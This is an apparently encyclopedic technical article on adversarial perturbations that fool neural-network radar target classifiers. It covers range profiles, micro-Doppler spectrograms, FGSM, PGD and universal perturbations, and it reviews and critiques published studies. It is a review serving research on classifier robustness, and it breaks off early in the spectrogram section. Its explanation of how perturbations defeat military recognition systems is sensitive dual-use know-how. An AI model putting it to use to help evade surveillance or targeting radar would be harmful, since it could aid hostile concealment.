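# Adversarial perturbations against radar range-profile and micro-Doppler target classifiers

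## How radar recognises a target without an image

Radar target recognition means identifying what kind of object returned an echo, for example which type of aircraft, which ship, or whether it was a drone or a bird. Some radars build a two-dimensional image and classify that. Long-range radars often have to cover a wide area at a high scan rate and cannot spare the processing for an image, so they reduce each target to a one-dimensional plot, as Brient, Velasco-Forero and Kassab (2026) explain in *Conditional Generative Models for High-Resolution Range Profiles*. This plot, called the high-resolution range profile (HRRP, or range profile), shows the target's echo strength against distance along the radar's line of sight. Radars can also recognise a target without an image from its micro-Doppler signature, the pattern of frequency shifts that rotating, swinging or vibrating parts add to the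 shift from the whole target's motion.

Researchers now train neural networks to name the target from either signal. In 2014 Szegedy and co-workers found that a small, calculated change to a photograph, called an adversarial perturbation, could make an accurate image classifier give a wrong answer. *Intelligent Radar Image Recognition Countermeasures*, a 2023 review by Gao, Zhang and colleagues, recounts this finding and the later discovery that radar classifiers fail in the same way. An experimenter working on a computer can alter any number in the input, but an opponent facing a radar in operation normally controls only the echo, through the target's shape, its moving parts or a transmitter. It is much less obvious that a calculated change can reach the classifier through the echo.

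### From pulse to range profile

A radar measures distance by timing echoes. An echo from range $R$ returns after $2R/c$ seconds, where $c$ is the speed of light, so echoes from two points $\Delta R$ apart along the line of sight arrive $2\Delta R/c$ seconds apart. The receiver can separate them only if that interval is longer than the pulse. A very short pulse can separate closely spaced points, but it carries little energy and gives a weak echo at long range.

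Pulse compression gets round this. The radar transmits a long pulse whose frequency sweeps across a band of width $B$, and the receiver correlates whatever comes back with a copy of the transmitted sweep. This correlation, known to engineers as matched filtering, collapses each long echo into a spike about $1/B$ seconds wide, however long the original pulse was. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JointHRRP-Net*, write the step as a convolution, $y(t) = r(t) * h(t)$, in which $r$ is the received signal, $h$ the filter and $y$ the range profile. Convolution is linear, so the target's echo, thermal noise and any jamming signal simply add up in the profile. Setting $2\Delta R/c$ equal to $1/B$ gives the range resolution:

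$$\Delta R = \frac{c}{2B}$$

For a bandwidth of 400 MHz, the range resolution is $3\times10^8 / (2 \times 4\times10^8) = 0.375$ m. Each distance bin of this size is called a range cell, and a 30 m aircraft flying straight at the radar fills about 80 of them. *Convolutional neural networks for radar HRRP target recognition and rejection* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses measurements of three aircraft from a radar with this bandwidth: a Yak-42 jet (36.4 m long, or 97 cells), an An-26 propeller aircraft (23.8 m, 63 cells) and a small Cessna Citation jet (14.4 m, 38 cells). Each recorded profile has 256 cells, so even the Yak-42 fills well under half of it, and the rest is background.

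Most of a target's echo comes from its scattering centres, which are parts such as edges and corners that return a strong, localised reflection. One range cell usually contains several of them, and the receiver picks up the sum of their waves. In the notation of Wan and colleagues, slightly simplified, the complex value in cell $l$ is

$$x_l = e^{j\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{V_l}\sigma_{li}\,e^{j\phi_{li}}$$

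where $V_l$ is the number of scattering centres in the cell, $\sigma_{li}$ the strength of each, $\phi_{li}$ its phase, and $\theta$ a phase common to the whole profile that depends on the distance to the target. Classifiers generally receive only the magnitude $|x_l|$. Taking the magnitude removes $\theta$, but the phases of the scattering centres relative to one another still matter a great deal. Two equal centres whose waves arrive in step produce a peak twice as high as either alone. Half a cycle out of step, they cancel.

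This is why a profile changes so quickly with viewing angle. The aircraft radar above has a wavelength of 5.4 cm. If two scattering centres share a range cell but sit 5 m apart across the line of sight, turning the aircraft by one degree moves one about 9 cm closer to the radar relative to the other. The difference between their round trips changes by about 17 cm, or more than three wavelengths. The peak in that cell can therefore fade and recover several times within one degree, even though a centre would have to lie more than 21 m off to the side for the same turn to move it a full cell along the profile. Brient and colleagues show the same sensitivity in over 900,000 profiles of more than 700 ships from a coastal radar, with clear differences between profiles of one ship at nearby angles.

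Larger turns change the outline as well. For a ship of length $L$ and width $W$, seen at an angle $a$ from its heading, they use the projected length

$$L\,|\cos a| + W\,|\sin a|$$

A ship 100 m long and 15 m wide thus covers 100 m of range when seen end-on, about 63 m at 60 degrees and 15 m from the side. Different parts of the superstructure also come into view or disappear behind others. The formula is coarse, and the measured ships depart from it near 180 degrees, probably because of the bridge.

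Profiles also vary in two ways that have nothing to do with the target's identity. Echo strength drops steeply with distance, so the same aircraft gives a much fainter profile far away than close by. The usual correction is to divide each profile by the square root of the sum of its squared values, which gives every profile the same overall size. The target can also sit a few cells to the left or right in the recorded window, depending on how well the radar has tracked it, so software has to align the profiles before a classifier can compare them. Wan and colleagues treat both corrections as prerequisites for recognition. Phase and alignment also make it harder for an attacker's calculated change to arrive intact.

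### From echo to micro-Doppler signature

The wave that returns from a point at range $R(t)$ has travelled $2R$, and its phase is $-4\pi R(t)/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the wavelength. Frequency is the rate of change of phase divided by $2\pi$. A point that approaches the radar at speed $v$ therefore shifts the frequency of its echo by

$$f_D = -\frac{2}{\lambda}\frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{2v}{\lambda}$$

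The tip of a drone blade with a radius of 0.12 m, turning 100 times a second, moves at $2\pi \times 0.12 \times 100 \approx 75$ m/s. At 10 GHz the wavelength is 3 cm, so the Doppler shift is $2 \times 75 / 0.03$, or about 5 kHz, when the tip is moving straight towards the radar. A quarter of a turn later the tip is moving across the line of sight and the shift is zero. After another quarter it is −5 kHz. The tip's shift therefore varies as a sine wave that repeats 100 times a second, and the shifts of points nearer the hub vary in the same way with smaller amplitudes. If the drone itself approaches at 10 m/s, the whole pattern is centred on a shift of about 0.7 kHz.

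The Doppler shift from the same blade varies with the radar's frequency. It is only 0.5 to 1 kHz in the L band, at 1 to 2 GHz, but nearly 39 kHz at 77 GHz, a frequency common in car radars. The shift also depends on the viewing angle, and it vanishes when the radar points straight along the rotor's axis, because the blade tips then move neither towards nor away from the radar.

To turn the raw echo into something a classifier can use, the processing first picks out the range cell that contains the target and keeps one complex number from it for every pulse. The result is a signal sampled at the pulse rate. Mustafa, Liaquat and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Level Robustness of Physics-Guided Micro-Doppler Descriptors*, describe the rest of the procedure for a public set of 77 GHz recordings. They chose the cell with the most energy, subtracted the signal's mean to remove the constant offset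 that appears at zero frequency, multiplied each short stretch by a window that tapers to zero at both ends, took its Fourier transform and squared the magnitude. Placed side by side, the spectra of successive stretches form a spectrogram, a plot of Doppler frequency against time. With $s(n)$ for the signal and $w$ for the window, column $k$ of the spectrogram is

$$S(f,k) = \left|\sum_{n} s(n)\,w(n-k)\,e^{-j2\pi f n}\right|^2$$

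(The stretches usually overlap, and some authors leave out the square.)

The window length determines how the rotor appears in the plot. A 1 ms window covers a tenth of a turn of the example blade, short enough to follow the sine wave, but it can only separate frequencies about 1 kHz apart. A 50 ms window covers five turns and can separate frequencies 20 Hz apart, but it is too long to follow the sine wave, so the rotor appears as evenly spaced steady lines, 200 Hz apart for a rotor with two blades. The pulse rate limits the range of frequency shifts the plot can show. The radar used for the 77 GHz recordings sends 17,000 pulses a second and can represent shifts only up to 8.5 kHz in either direction, so the echo of a faster part folds back into the plot at a false frequency.

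According to *Micro-Doppler based Target Recognition with Radars* (Hanif, Muaz and colleagues, 2021), birds beat their wings between 2 and 20 times a second, and their spectrograms are narrower than those of drones and usually lopsided. A rotor with an even number of blades, by contrast, produces a symmetrical spectrogram.

A spectrogram has one awkward property for classification. Two recordings of the same walking person differ if one begins with the left leg forward and the other in mid-stride. The cadence-velocity diagram removes the difference by means of another Fourier transform, this time along the time axis at each Doppler frequency:

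$$C(f,\varepsilon) = \left|\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} S(f,k)\,e^{-j2\pi \varepsilon k/K}\right|$$

Here $K$ is the number of columns and $\varepsilon$ indexes the cadence, which is how often a given Doppler frequency recurs. In *Assessment of Micro-Doppler based road targets recognition*, Striano, Ilioudis and colleagues (2020) simulated a walking person and obtained a vertical line at zero cadence, from the steady part of the motion, and another at 1.36 Hz, from a movement that repeats about every 0.7 seconds. Starting the recording $d$ columns later multiplies each term of the transform by $e^{j2\pi\varepsilon d/K}$, which has magnitude one, so taking the magnitude removes it. This is exact when the recording contains a whole number of cycles. Researchers have also tried using the diagram to protect against adversarial perturbations.

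### The classifiers and what is known of their use

Convolutional networks are the usual choice for range profiles. They slide short filters along the cells and respond to local arrangements of peaks, more or less wherever these occur. Recurrent networks go through the cells in order and carry a running summary forward, which suits long-range patterns such as the distance between nose and tail. Generative models learn to reproduce profiles as well as label them. Wang, Zhao and Wang (2026) list all three families in *P-SER* and object that these networks learn statistical regularities in the training data that may have little to do with the target's physical make-up. Their example is a group of radar reflectors at sea, whose few concentrated peaks can resemble those of a ship and may hold most of the profile's energy.

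Wan and colleagues classified the three aircraft with 92.6% accuracy using a convolutional network that took the plain profile as input, and with 95.3% accuracy using one that took a two-dimensional version, made by Fourier-transforming short stretches of the complex profile along range. Matching against stored templates was 62.4% accurate. The networks' results are good, but the problem was easy because the aircraft have very different lengths and there was little noise. Most of the range-profile attack studies that Gao and colleagues review use the same three aircraft.

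Ships are harder to recognise. In a second paper, *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness*, Brient, Velasco-Forero and Kassab (2026) trained networks to identify individual ships from measured profiles. A residual network (a convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers) identified 64% of single profiles correctly in a set of 100 ships, many of them similar in size, and 74% in a more varied set of 93. When the network also received the viewing angle, its accuracy rose to about 74% and 79% respectively. On ten classes of vehicle, using profiles derived from MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of military vehicles, the residual network scored 89% without the angle and 95% with it.

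They also fed sequences of profiles to two kinds of recurrent network and to a transformer, a network that compares all positions in a sequence with one another. On the 100-ship set, one recurrent network's score rose from 43% to 94% when it was given the angles. That result is suspiciously good, and they say the network may have learned which ships happened to appear at which angles.

For micro-Doppler, convolutional networks treat the spectrogram or the cadence-velocity diagram as an image. Older methods reduce it to a few measurements. Mustafa and colleagues computed ten, including the spread of Doppler frequencies and the share of energy away from zero, and gave them to a support vector machine and a random forest, two standard classifiers that are not neural networks. Both averaged about 92% at separating drones, birds and plain reflectors, on just over a hundred spectrograms. Striano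 and colleagues compared features of the cadence-velocity diagram with stored examples and correctly separated people, dogs and cyclists about 96% of the time in heavy noise, though all the targets were simulated.

The best public information about working systems comes from drone surveillance. *A Review of Automatic Classification of Drones Using Radar* (Ahmad, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) draws on recordings from the Thales Gamekeeper, a commercial L-band radar that covers a quarter-circle out to 7.5 km. At six sites in Britain and France, it tracked on average between about 6,500 and 11,200 objects an hour. Nearly all were birds, cars and other objects that the classifier must not label as drones. Rotor echoes help identify drones, but they are 15 to 20 dB weaker than the echo from the drone's body, or between a thirtieth and a hundredth of its power. They fade out at long range, and roof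 fans and air-conditioning units produce similar echoes.

In 25 live trials, an experimental classifier from the same group was right 97% of the time overall. It labelled the drones correctly in 83% of radar updates, raised 3.4 false alarms an hour and took about nine seconds on average to recognise a drone. The classifier was a decision tree that combined micro-Doppler with features of the flight path, such as speed and height. Perturbing the micro-Doppler signature alone would leave the flight-path features unchanged. According to the paper, the commercial product uses its own proprietary classifier, so the trial results do not describe that product's performance.

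There is less public evidence that radars in service recognise aircraft, ships and vehicles. Hanif and colleagues trace the idea to experiments in 1937, and note that Merrill Skolnik proposed in his 1980 radar textbook that aircraft could be identified by the modulation their jet engines impose on the echo. The aircraft and ship profiles above are real measurements, but the networks are research models, and their results do not establish what any operational radar runs.

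### What an adversarial perturbation is

Training a network means adjusting its weights so as to reduce a loss, $\mathcal{L}(f(x), y)$. Here $x$ is the input, $f(x)$ the network's output and $y$ the correct class, and the loss is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. An attack turns this procedure around. It holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input so as to raise the loss. Gao and colleagues define the adversarial perturbation $\delta$ as the solution of an optimisation problem, namely the smallest change that alters the network's answer:

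$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max f(x+\delta) \neq y$$

A closely related version fixes a size limit $\epsilon$ in advance and looks for the most damaging change within it:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

The size limit is essential to the definition because it excludes imitation, a much older form of deception. If an attacker replaced a bomber's signal with an airliner's, even a faultless classifier would label it "airliner".

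Two measures of size are common. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

L-infinity and L2 limits permit different perturbations. A profile of 256 cells, scaled to an L2 norm of 1, has a root-mean-square cell value of $1/\sqrt{256}$, or about 0.06. An L-infinity limit of 0.005 lets every cell change by a small fraction of that. If all the cells change by the full 0.005, the L2 norm of the perturbation is $16 \times 0.005 = 0.08$, and its energy is about 22 dB below that of the profile. An L2 limit of 0.08 would allow the same perturbation, but it would also let the attacker concentrate the whole change in one cell and add a visible new peak. A robustness figure therefore means little unless it is reported with the norm. Some studies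 use a third measure, the L0 norm, which counts how many values change.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes a perturbation in one step. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a list that records for each cell how much the loss rises when the value in that cell rises slightly. For small changes the loss grows by about $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$. Under an L-infinity limit, each term is largest when $\delta_i$ has the full permitted size and the same sign as $g_i$, so the best choice is

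$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

A small perturbation can be enough because its effects add up across the range cells. If all 256 entries of $g$ have the same magnitude and each cell contributes one unit, the calculated perturbation gives every contribution the same sign, for a total of 256 units. Random noise of the same size produces contributions of both signs, which partly cancel and typically leave a net effect of about $\sqrt{256} = 16$ units. A classifier that handles noise well may therefore still fail against a calculated perturbation no larger than the noise.

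FGSM assumes that the loss keeps rising at the same rate all the way to the limit. In a real network the slope changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and computing the gradient afresh at each one:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x_k),y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than $\epsilon$. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves the result back to the nearest point within the size limit. Under L-infinity, it clips each cell to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. Under L2, it shrinks the whole perturbation to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer, and the step usually follows the gradient itself instead of its sign. (The method is called "descent" because it comes from minimisation, although the attacker is increasing the loss.) The search often starts at a random point within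 the limit, and an attacker can run it several times and keep the best result. PGD needs one gradient calculation per step and generally finds more damaging perturbations than FGSM, so resistance to FGSM alone is weak evidence that a classifier is robust.

Both methods need a gradient. An attacker can compute one directly from a neural network but not from a decision tree or a random forest, which would require a different method.

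### Kinds of attack

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights, and can compute the gradient exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot access the classifier's internals. Gao and colleagues also distinguish a grey-box case, in which the attacker knows the network's design but not its weights.

A black-box attacker has two main options. The attacker can submit many inputs to the classifier and use its answers to find an error by trial, or train a separate classifier, called a surrogate, compute the perturbation on that, and hope that it also fools the real one. A perturbation that does so is said to transfer. The first option seems impractical against radar because an aircraft's crew cannot see which label a hostile radar has just assigned to it. Gao and colleagues likewise note that in non-cooperative recognition neither side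 has prior knowledge of the other and the attacker gets no feedback. That leaves transfer, but they report that perturbations computed on one network tend to transfer poorly to another unless the method is specifically designed for it.

An untargeted attack tries to cause any wrong answer by raising the loss for the true class, while a targeted attack tries to cause one chosen wrong answer by lowering the loss for that class. The attack success rate is the share of perturbed inputs that produce the error the attacker wanted, so a given rate is harder to achieve with a targeted attack. The rate also depends on the number of classes. With only three aircraft, there are two possible wrong answers, so if errors were split evenly between them, a targeted attack would hit its chosen class half the time.

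FGSM and PGD, as written above, produce a perturbation for one input. A universal perturbation is a single $\delta$ that works on many inputs. The attacker finds it by raising the average loss over a set of examples under the same size limit. It is usually weaker on any given input than a perturbation computed for that input. But it is far more practical for a radar target, because the profile changes within one degree of turn and the perturbation would otherwise have to be recalculated constantly.

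All of these attacks take place after training. Gao and colleagues distinguish them from backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with the training data or process so that the trained network errs whenever a certain trigger pattern appears. In 2023 they knew of no published backdoor study on radar image recognition, which they define to include range profiles. They also observed that most radar attack research until then had assumed white-box access.

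## Perturbations computed for range profiles

The earliest attacks on range-profile classifiers were carried out entirely in software. The experimenter calculated a change for every range cell of a recorded profile, added it to the profile and gave the result to the network. Little of this is specific to radar. According to Gao and colleagues, methods developed for photographs also work on one-dimensional input and take little computation, but the resulting changes are hard to turn into a signal. The attacks therefore measure how small a change can defeat a classifier under the conditions most favorable to the attacker.

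### A linear classifier

For small changes a network behaves almost linearly, so a purely linear classifier can put numbers on the attacker's advantage over random noise. Suppose it has to tell two types of aircraft apart from a profile of 256 cells. It multiplies the amplitude $x_i$ in each cell by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the products:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{256} w_i x_i$$

A positive score $s$ means one type and a negative score the other. Suppose the profile has unit energy, meaning its squared amplitudes sum to 1, and the weights have unit norm and equal magnitude. Each weight is then $+1/16$ or $-1/16$.

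Most profiles have a score close to zero. If a profile's peaks fall on positive and negative weights without any pattern, the score is typically about $\pm 1/16$, or $\pm 0.06$. A profile whose peaks fall mostly on positive weights scores higher. When half the weights are positive, the highest possible score is 0.71, reached by a profile spread evenly over the positive cells and empty everywhere else.

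Now let the attacker change every cell by 0.01, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. All 256 contributions have the same sign:

$$\Delta s = 256 \times \frac{0.01}{16} = 0.16$$

With random signs, the score typically moves by only $\sqrt{256} \times 0.01/16 = 0.01$, about a sixth of a typical score. The calculated perturbation moves it by 0.16, more than twice a typical score. Both perturbations have the same energy, $256 \times 0.01^2 = 0.0256$, which is about 16 dB less than the profile's. Random perturbations would have to be 16 times larger in every cell to typically move the score by 0.16, and they would then have about 8 dB more energy than the profile.

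Equal weights are the best case for an attacker who can change each cell by at most $\epsilon$. The largest possible shift is $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, and for weights of unit norm that sum is greatest when they are all the same size. If the classifier ignored three quarters of the cells and gave the other 64 a weight of $1/8$ each, a limit of 0.01 would allow a shift of only 0.08. Under a limit on each cell, the largest possible shift can grow with the number of cells, but under an L2 limit of 0.16 it is 0.16 however many cells there are. The example is therefore not evidence that finer range resolution makes a classifier easier to fool.

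Range profiles also restrict the attacker in a way that most photographs do not, because the classifier receives amplitudes, which cannot fall below zero. In a cell with no echo, the attacker can therefore add but not subtract. An An-26 flying straight at the radar fills about 63 of the 256 cells. Suppose the other 193 are empty and half of the weights are negative. The attacker can still use all 63 target cells, provided each has an amplitude of at least 0.01, but only about 96 of the empty ones. The shift falls from 0.16 to about 0.10. If the attacker changes only the target cells, the shift is 0.04.

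Real backgrounds contain some noise, which leaves a little room for subtraction. But if an experimenter's software allows amplitudes to go negative, the experiment tests inputs that no receiver could produce, and it will overstate the danger. (A photograph has the same limit at black, but few photographs are black over three quarters of their area.)

### The Robust HRRP Attack

A perturbation matched to the weights cell by cell is sensitive to position. If the weights in the linear example alternate in sign from one cell to the next, moving the perturbation by one cell puts every change on a weight of the wrong sign. The shift in the classifier's output goes from 0.16 to −0.16, so the attack pushes the classifier towards the right answer. If the weights instead keep the same sign over runs of eight cells, seven in eight changes still match after the move, and the output shifts by 0.12.

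Errors in the perturbation's strength matter less. A perturbation that arrives at half its intended amplitude shifts the score by 0.08, which is enough to change the classifier's answer for only some profiles. Normalising the profile does not correct the error, because it scales the target's echo and the perturbation by the same factor.

Yuan, Wan and Chen dealt with both kinds of error in 2019, in a four-page conference paper called *Robust attack on deep learning based radar HRRP target recognition*. Gao and colleagues identify it as the first work to turn the standard image attacks on range profiles. The method, the Robust HRRP Attack, is a version of FGSM modified so that the perturbation tolerates errors in its position and amplitude. The general recipe for tolerance of this sort is to raise the average loss over many possible errors, rather than the loss for one perfect placement:

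$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(x + a\,T_s\delta),\,y\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $T_s$ shifts the perturbation by $s$ cells, $a$ scales its strength, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $s$ and $a$. Averaging largely cancels any part of the gradient that changes sign from cell to cell, so the remaining gradient is broader. The resulting perturbation is somewhat less effective when perfectly aligned, but it still works when slightly misplaced.

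Yuan, Wan and Chen used measured profiles of the An-26, the Yak-42 and the Cessna Citation, and had white-box access to a convolutional network they had designed. In the example that Gao and colleagues reproduce, the network labels an An-26 profile "Yak-42" after a change to every range cell. The Yak-42 is about 1.5 times as long as the An-26. Small changes in amplitude would be unlikely to confuse a person comparing the two outlines, so the network evidently relied on finer detail than length.

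The attack was untargeted, so it did not aim for the "Yak-42" label that the network produced. A single profile also cannot show how often the method succeeds. Although the method allows for misplacement of the perturbation, Gao and colleagues class the attack as purely digital because it includes no means of producing the perturbation in an echo. The allowance covers two kinds of error in how the perturbation arrives, but not changes in the profile itself as the aircraft turns.

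### Four algorithms for single and universal perturbations

In *Adversarial attacks on deep-learning-based radar range profile target recognition*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2020) still described it as an open question whether these classifiers could be attacked. They answered it with four algorithms. Two compute a perturbation for a single profile, which they call fine-grained, and two compute universal perturbations.

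Their untargeted attack on a single profile uses binary search. In the linear classifier, the direction of the best change is known, so the attacker only has to find its size. Suppose the profile's score is 0.11 on the correct side of zero. A change of 0.01 per cell moves the score by 0.16 and flips the answer, so the attacker tries half of that. A change of 0.005 moves the score by only 0.08, which is too little. The midpoint, 0.0075, succeeds, and 0.00625 then fails. After these four trials, the attacker knows that the smallest sufficient change is between 0.00625 and 0.0075, and each further trial halves the interval. The search yields a perturbation barely large enough to flip the answer, and its size measures how close the profile is to being misclassified. The method assumes that every larger change also flips the answer, which is true for a linear classifier but not for every network.

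The targeted attack on a single profile is iterative. Such attacks usually resemble PGD, except that each step lowers the loss for the class the attacker wants. Iteration matters more here than in an untargeted attack, where almost any step away from the true class eventually crosses some decision boundary. The boundary with one particular class may be further away and in a different direction, and the gradient at the starting point is a poor guide to it.

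Universal perturbations had been known for some years in image recognition. *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability* (2021), a study of radar-based activity recognition, credits Moosavi-Dezfooli and co-workers with showing that they exist for deep networks and that one network can have several. For a linear classifier, the perturbation is already universal. The signs of the weights do not depend on the input, so the same change moves every profile's score by the same 0.16. This is slightly inexact because amplitudes cannot go below zero and different profiles are empty in different places. The gradient of a real network varies between profiles, so a universal perturbation can work only to the extent that those gradients are similar.

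Huang and colleagues obtained their untargeted universal perturbation by aggregating several fine-grained ones. The crudest way to do this would be a majority vote on the sign of the change in each cell. If 100 perturbations each agree with a common pattern in 60% of the cells, and their disagreements are independent, then about 60 votes in any one cell match the pattern, give or take 5, and the majority recovers the pattern's sign in about 97% of cells. Without a common pattern, the votes would cancel and leave noise. Independence is an optimistic assumption for radar, because perturbations computed at neighbouring viewing angles probably share errors as well as the pattern.

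The targeted universal perturbation is a scaled-up version of one fine-grained perturbation. If a change moves one profile just over the boundary into the chosen class, a larger change in the same direction may move others over too, including some that started further away. Scaling takes little computation but greatly increases the energy required. Tripling the amplitude multiplies the energy by nine, which in the linear example would raise the perturbation from 16 dB below the profile to about 6 dB below it. With enough scaling, the attack gradually becomes imitation, because the added signal starts to look like a target in its own right.

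Wan, one of the three researchers behind the Robust HRRP Attack, used another method to compute universal perturbations for the three aircraft in a 2020 doctoral thesis at Xidian University. Gao and colleagues report that Wan found them by optimisation, which does not require separate perturbations for single profiles. Wan's attacks were white-box and included targeted and untargeted versions.

### Vehicle profiles, transfer and noise

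According to Gao and colleagues, Huang and colleagues used range profiles recovered from the MSTAR images of military vehicles, not the three aircraft. *A Novel Multi-Input Bidirectional LSTM and HMM Based Approach for Target Recognition* (2019), an earlier study by Fei Gao, Huang and colleagues, used the same kind of data. A radar image of this type combines echoes collected over a small span of viewing angles, and a Fourier transform across the line of sight can turn it back into a stack of range profiles. The echoes are real measurements, but profiles from one image come from similar viewing angles, so splitting them between the training and test sets makes the test too easy.

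Gao and colleagues describe work by Li, Hu and co-workers in which a network trained on radar images relied heavily on the background instead of the target. Range profiles derived from such images still contain echoes from the ground around the vehicle, so a perturbation might succeed by disturbing cues that would be absent if the same vehicle stood in a different field.

Huang and colleagues tested a convolutional network and a fully connected one, in which every unit receives every range cell. They report that their universal perturbations transferred and also generalised to profiles not used to compute them. Gao and colleagues point out that black-box perturbations take too long to compute for use against a radar in real time. A universal perturbation avoids this delay because the attacker can prepare it beforehand.

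The transfer result deserves some caution because two networks that learn from the same profiles have a lot in common even if their designs differ, and an opponent would rarely have the other side's training data. Peng and co-workers (2022) came closer to the opponent's situation in a later experiment on radar images. They computed universal perturbations without any samples from the training set and, according to Gao and colleagues, fooled classifiers more than 60% of the time. No comparable figure seems to exist for range profiles.

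Huang and colleagues also found their perturbations more damaging than random noise. Without this comparison, the damage could be explained by the networks being bad at handling any disturbance. However, the test is easy to pass. In the linear example, a calculated change has 16 times the effect of random signs of equal size, so even a badly misaligned perturbation would do better than noise. Shuffling the perturbation among the range cells, or applying one computed for a different profile, would be more informative, because either would keep the sizes of the changes the same and show how much their exact arrangement matters.

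The paper's own verdict is restrained: the altered profiles "have certain aggressiveness", and the classifiers carry potential security risks.

### What three aircraft can show

A test with three aircraft is enough to show that the weakness exists. Telling three aircraft apart is easy and should leave wide margins for error. If a small calculated change to the profiles still makes a network misclassify them, good accuracy on clean profiles does not guarantee robustness.

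Success rates do not carry over easily to problems with more classes. If an attack only scrambles the network's answer, so that every class is equally likely, it has a 67% success rate as an untargeted attack on three aircraft classes and 33% as a targeted one. With ten vehicles the rates are 90% and 10%, and with a hundred ships they are 99% and 1%. A targeted success rate of 40% would therefore be barely better than chance on the aircraft but far above chance on the ships.

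Using only three classes also makes it hard to see a pattern in the errors. There are only six ways to mistake one aircraft for another, compared with 90 for ten vehicles and 9,900 for a hundred ships. According to Gao and colleagues, Li, Huang and co-workers (2021) found that perturbed radar images tend to be classified into a few particular classes. If that holds for range profiles, some misclassifications would be easy to produce and others almost impossible, but an experiment with only two wrong answers for each aircraft could hardly reveal this.

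Thousands of recorded profiles do not make up for the small number of aircraft. A universal perturbation that works on unseen profiles of the same An-26 has generalised across viewing angles and noise. These data cannot show whether it would work on a different An-26 with other equipment under its wings.

It is unclear whether these results overstate or understate how robust the classifiers are. Testing on three aircraft may make them look too robust, because with many similar targets the classes lie closer together and smaller changes should be enough to cause errors. But networks trained on few examples tend to overfit, and Gao and colleagues mention a common view that overfitting makes a network sensitive to small perturbations, which would make these classifiers look too fragile. The early studies also used small, custom-built networks, and in radar-image experiments described in the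 same review, more complex networks were easier to attack. Only tests on larger and more varied sets of profiles could settle which effect dominates.

### Ships and later work

Ships would provide such a test, but as of December 2026 there appears to be no published attack on their range profiles. The coastal-radar recordings described earlier could supply the data. Networks misidentify many of those ships even without an attack, so an experimenter would have to count success only among profiles that the network originally classified correctly. Brient and colleagues warn that some labels are much more common than others in this field. A universal perturbation computed from the average loss would therefore mostly be fitted to the ships that appear most often.

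Networks that take the viewing angle into account can classify ships more accurately. Brient and colleagues estimated the angle from the movements that ships broadcast over AIS, the automatic identification system, and the estimates were good enough to keep this gain. Such a network effectively uses different weights at different angles, so a single perturbation would have to work against all of them. Nobody seems to have tested whether this makes ship classifiers harder to fool.

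Research after 2020 moved away from changing every cell. In 2022 Du, Cong and co-workers changed only a few vulnerable range cells that a jammer might reach. They tested these changes on four standard network designs instead of a custom one, but still with the same three aircraft. Gao and colleagues knew of no defences designed for range profiles when their review appeared in July 2023. *A Contrastive-Based Adversarial Training Algorithm for HRRP Target Recognition* (2023), which describes one, appeared within weeks.

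Very little work from 2025 and 2026 deals with perturbations computed for range profiles. The one clear example is *Robustness of Radar Intelligent Recognition Models Under Adversarial Samples Attacks* by Shen, Chen and Zhong (2026), which again used three types of air target, with 6,000 measured samples. Its attacks were FGSM, PGD and transfer from another network, all familiar by 2020.

Recent work on robustness has concentrated on ordinary jamming rather than adversarial perturbations. *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming* (2025) studies jammers that record slices of the radar's pulse and send them back, and its authors knew of no effective method for recognising targets under jamming. Zhao and colleagues observed in 2026 that most recognition methods for range profiles still assume the input contains only the target or is only mildly corrupted.

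## Perturbations computed for micro-Doppler spectrograms

Many micro-Doppler classifiers process the spectrogram as an image, so attack methods developed for photographs work on it almost unchanged. Nearly all the published attacks concern radar used to monitor people, either to recognise their activity or to identify them.

### How a spectrogram becomes a picture

The Fourier transform produces a power value for each Doppler frequency at each moment. These values cover a huge range, because a torso reflects far more than a hand. Software therefore usually converts them to decibels, discards everything below a certain floor and spreads the rest over 256 levels of brightness. If the strongest value is $S_{\max}$ and the floor lies $D$ decibels below it, a power $S$ becomes the level

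$$p = 255\left(1 + \frac{10\log_{10}(S/S_{\max})}{D}\right)$$

Many researchers then replace the grey levels with false colours, which gives each pixel three numbers instead of one. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to these numbers and applies FGSM or PGD as before. Authors usually state the limit on the perturbation's size as a fraction of 255, so a limit of 16/255 lets each number change by up to 16 levels.

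On a grey scale with $D = 80$, 16 levels correspond to 5 dB. Because the scale is logarithmic, this is a factor of 3.2 in power for bright and dark pixels alike. Brightening a pixel at the top of the scale by 5 dB requires adding an echo with 78% of the existing amplitude, exactly in phase. For a pixel 60 dB further down, the added echo can be a thousand times weaker in amplitude. Both changes are the same size under an L-infinity limit on pixels, although the first takes a million times the power of the second. Unlike the limits on range profiles in the previous section, a limit on pixels therefore cannot be converted into energy without knowing which pixels changed.

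### Early attacks on activity recognition

*Adversarial Vulnerability in Doppler-based Human Activity Recognition* (Yang, Zhao and Yan, 2020) describes the first attack on a Doppler classifier, a small convolutional network whose input was 256 samples of motion-sensor output rather than a spectrogram. The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) lists a 2020 attack on a Doppler sensor as the first on activity recognition by wireless sensing, and classes it as digital.

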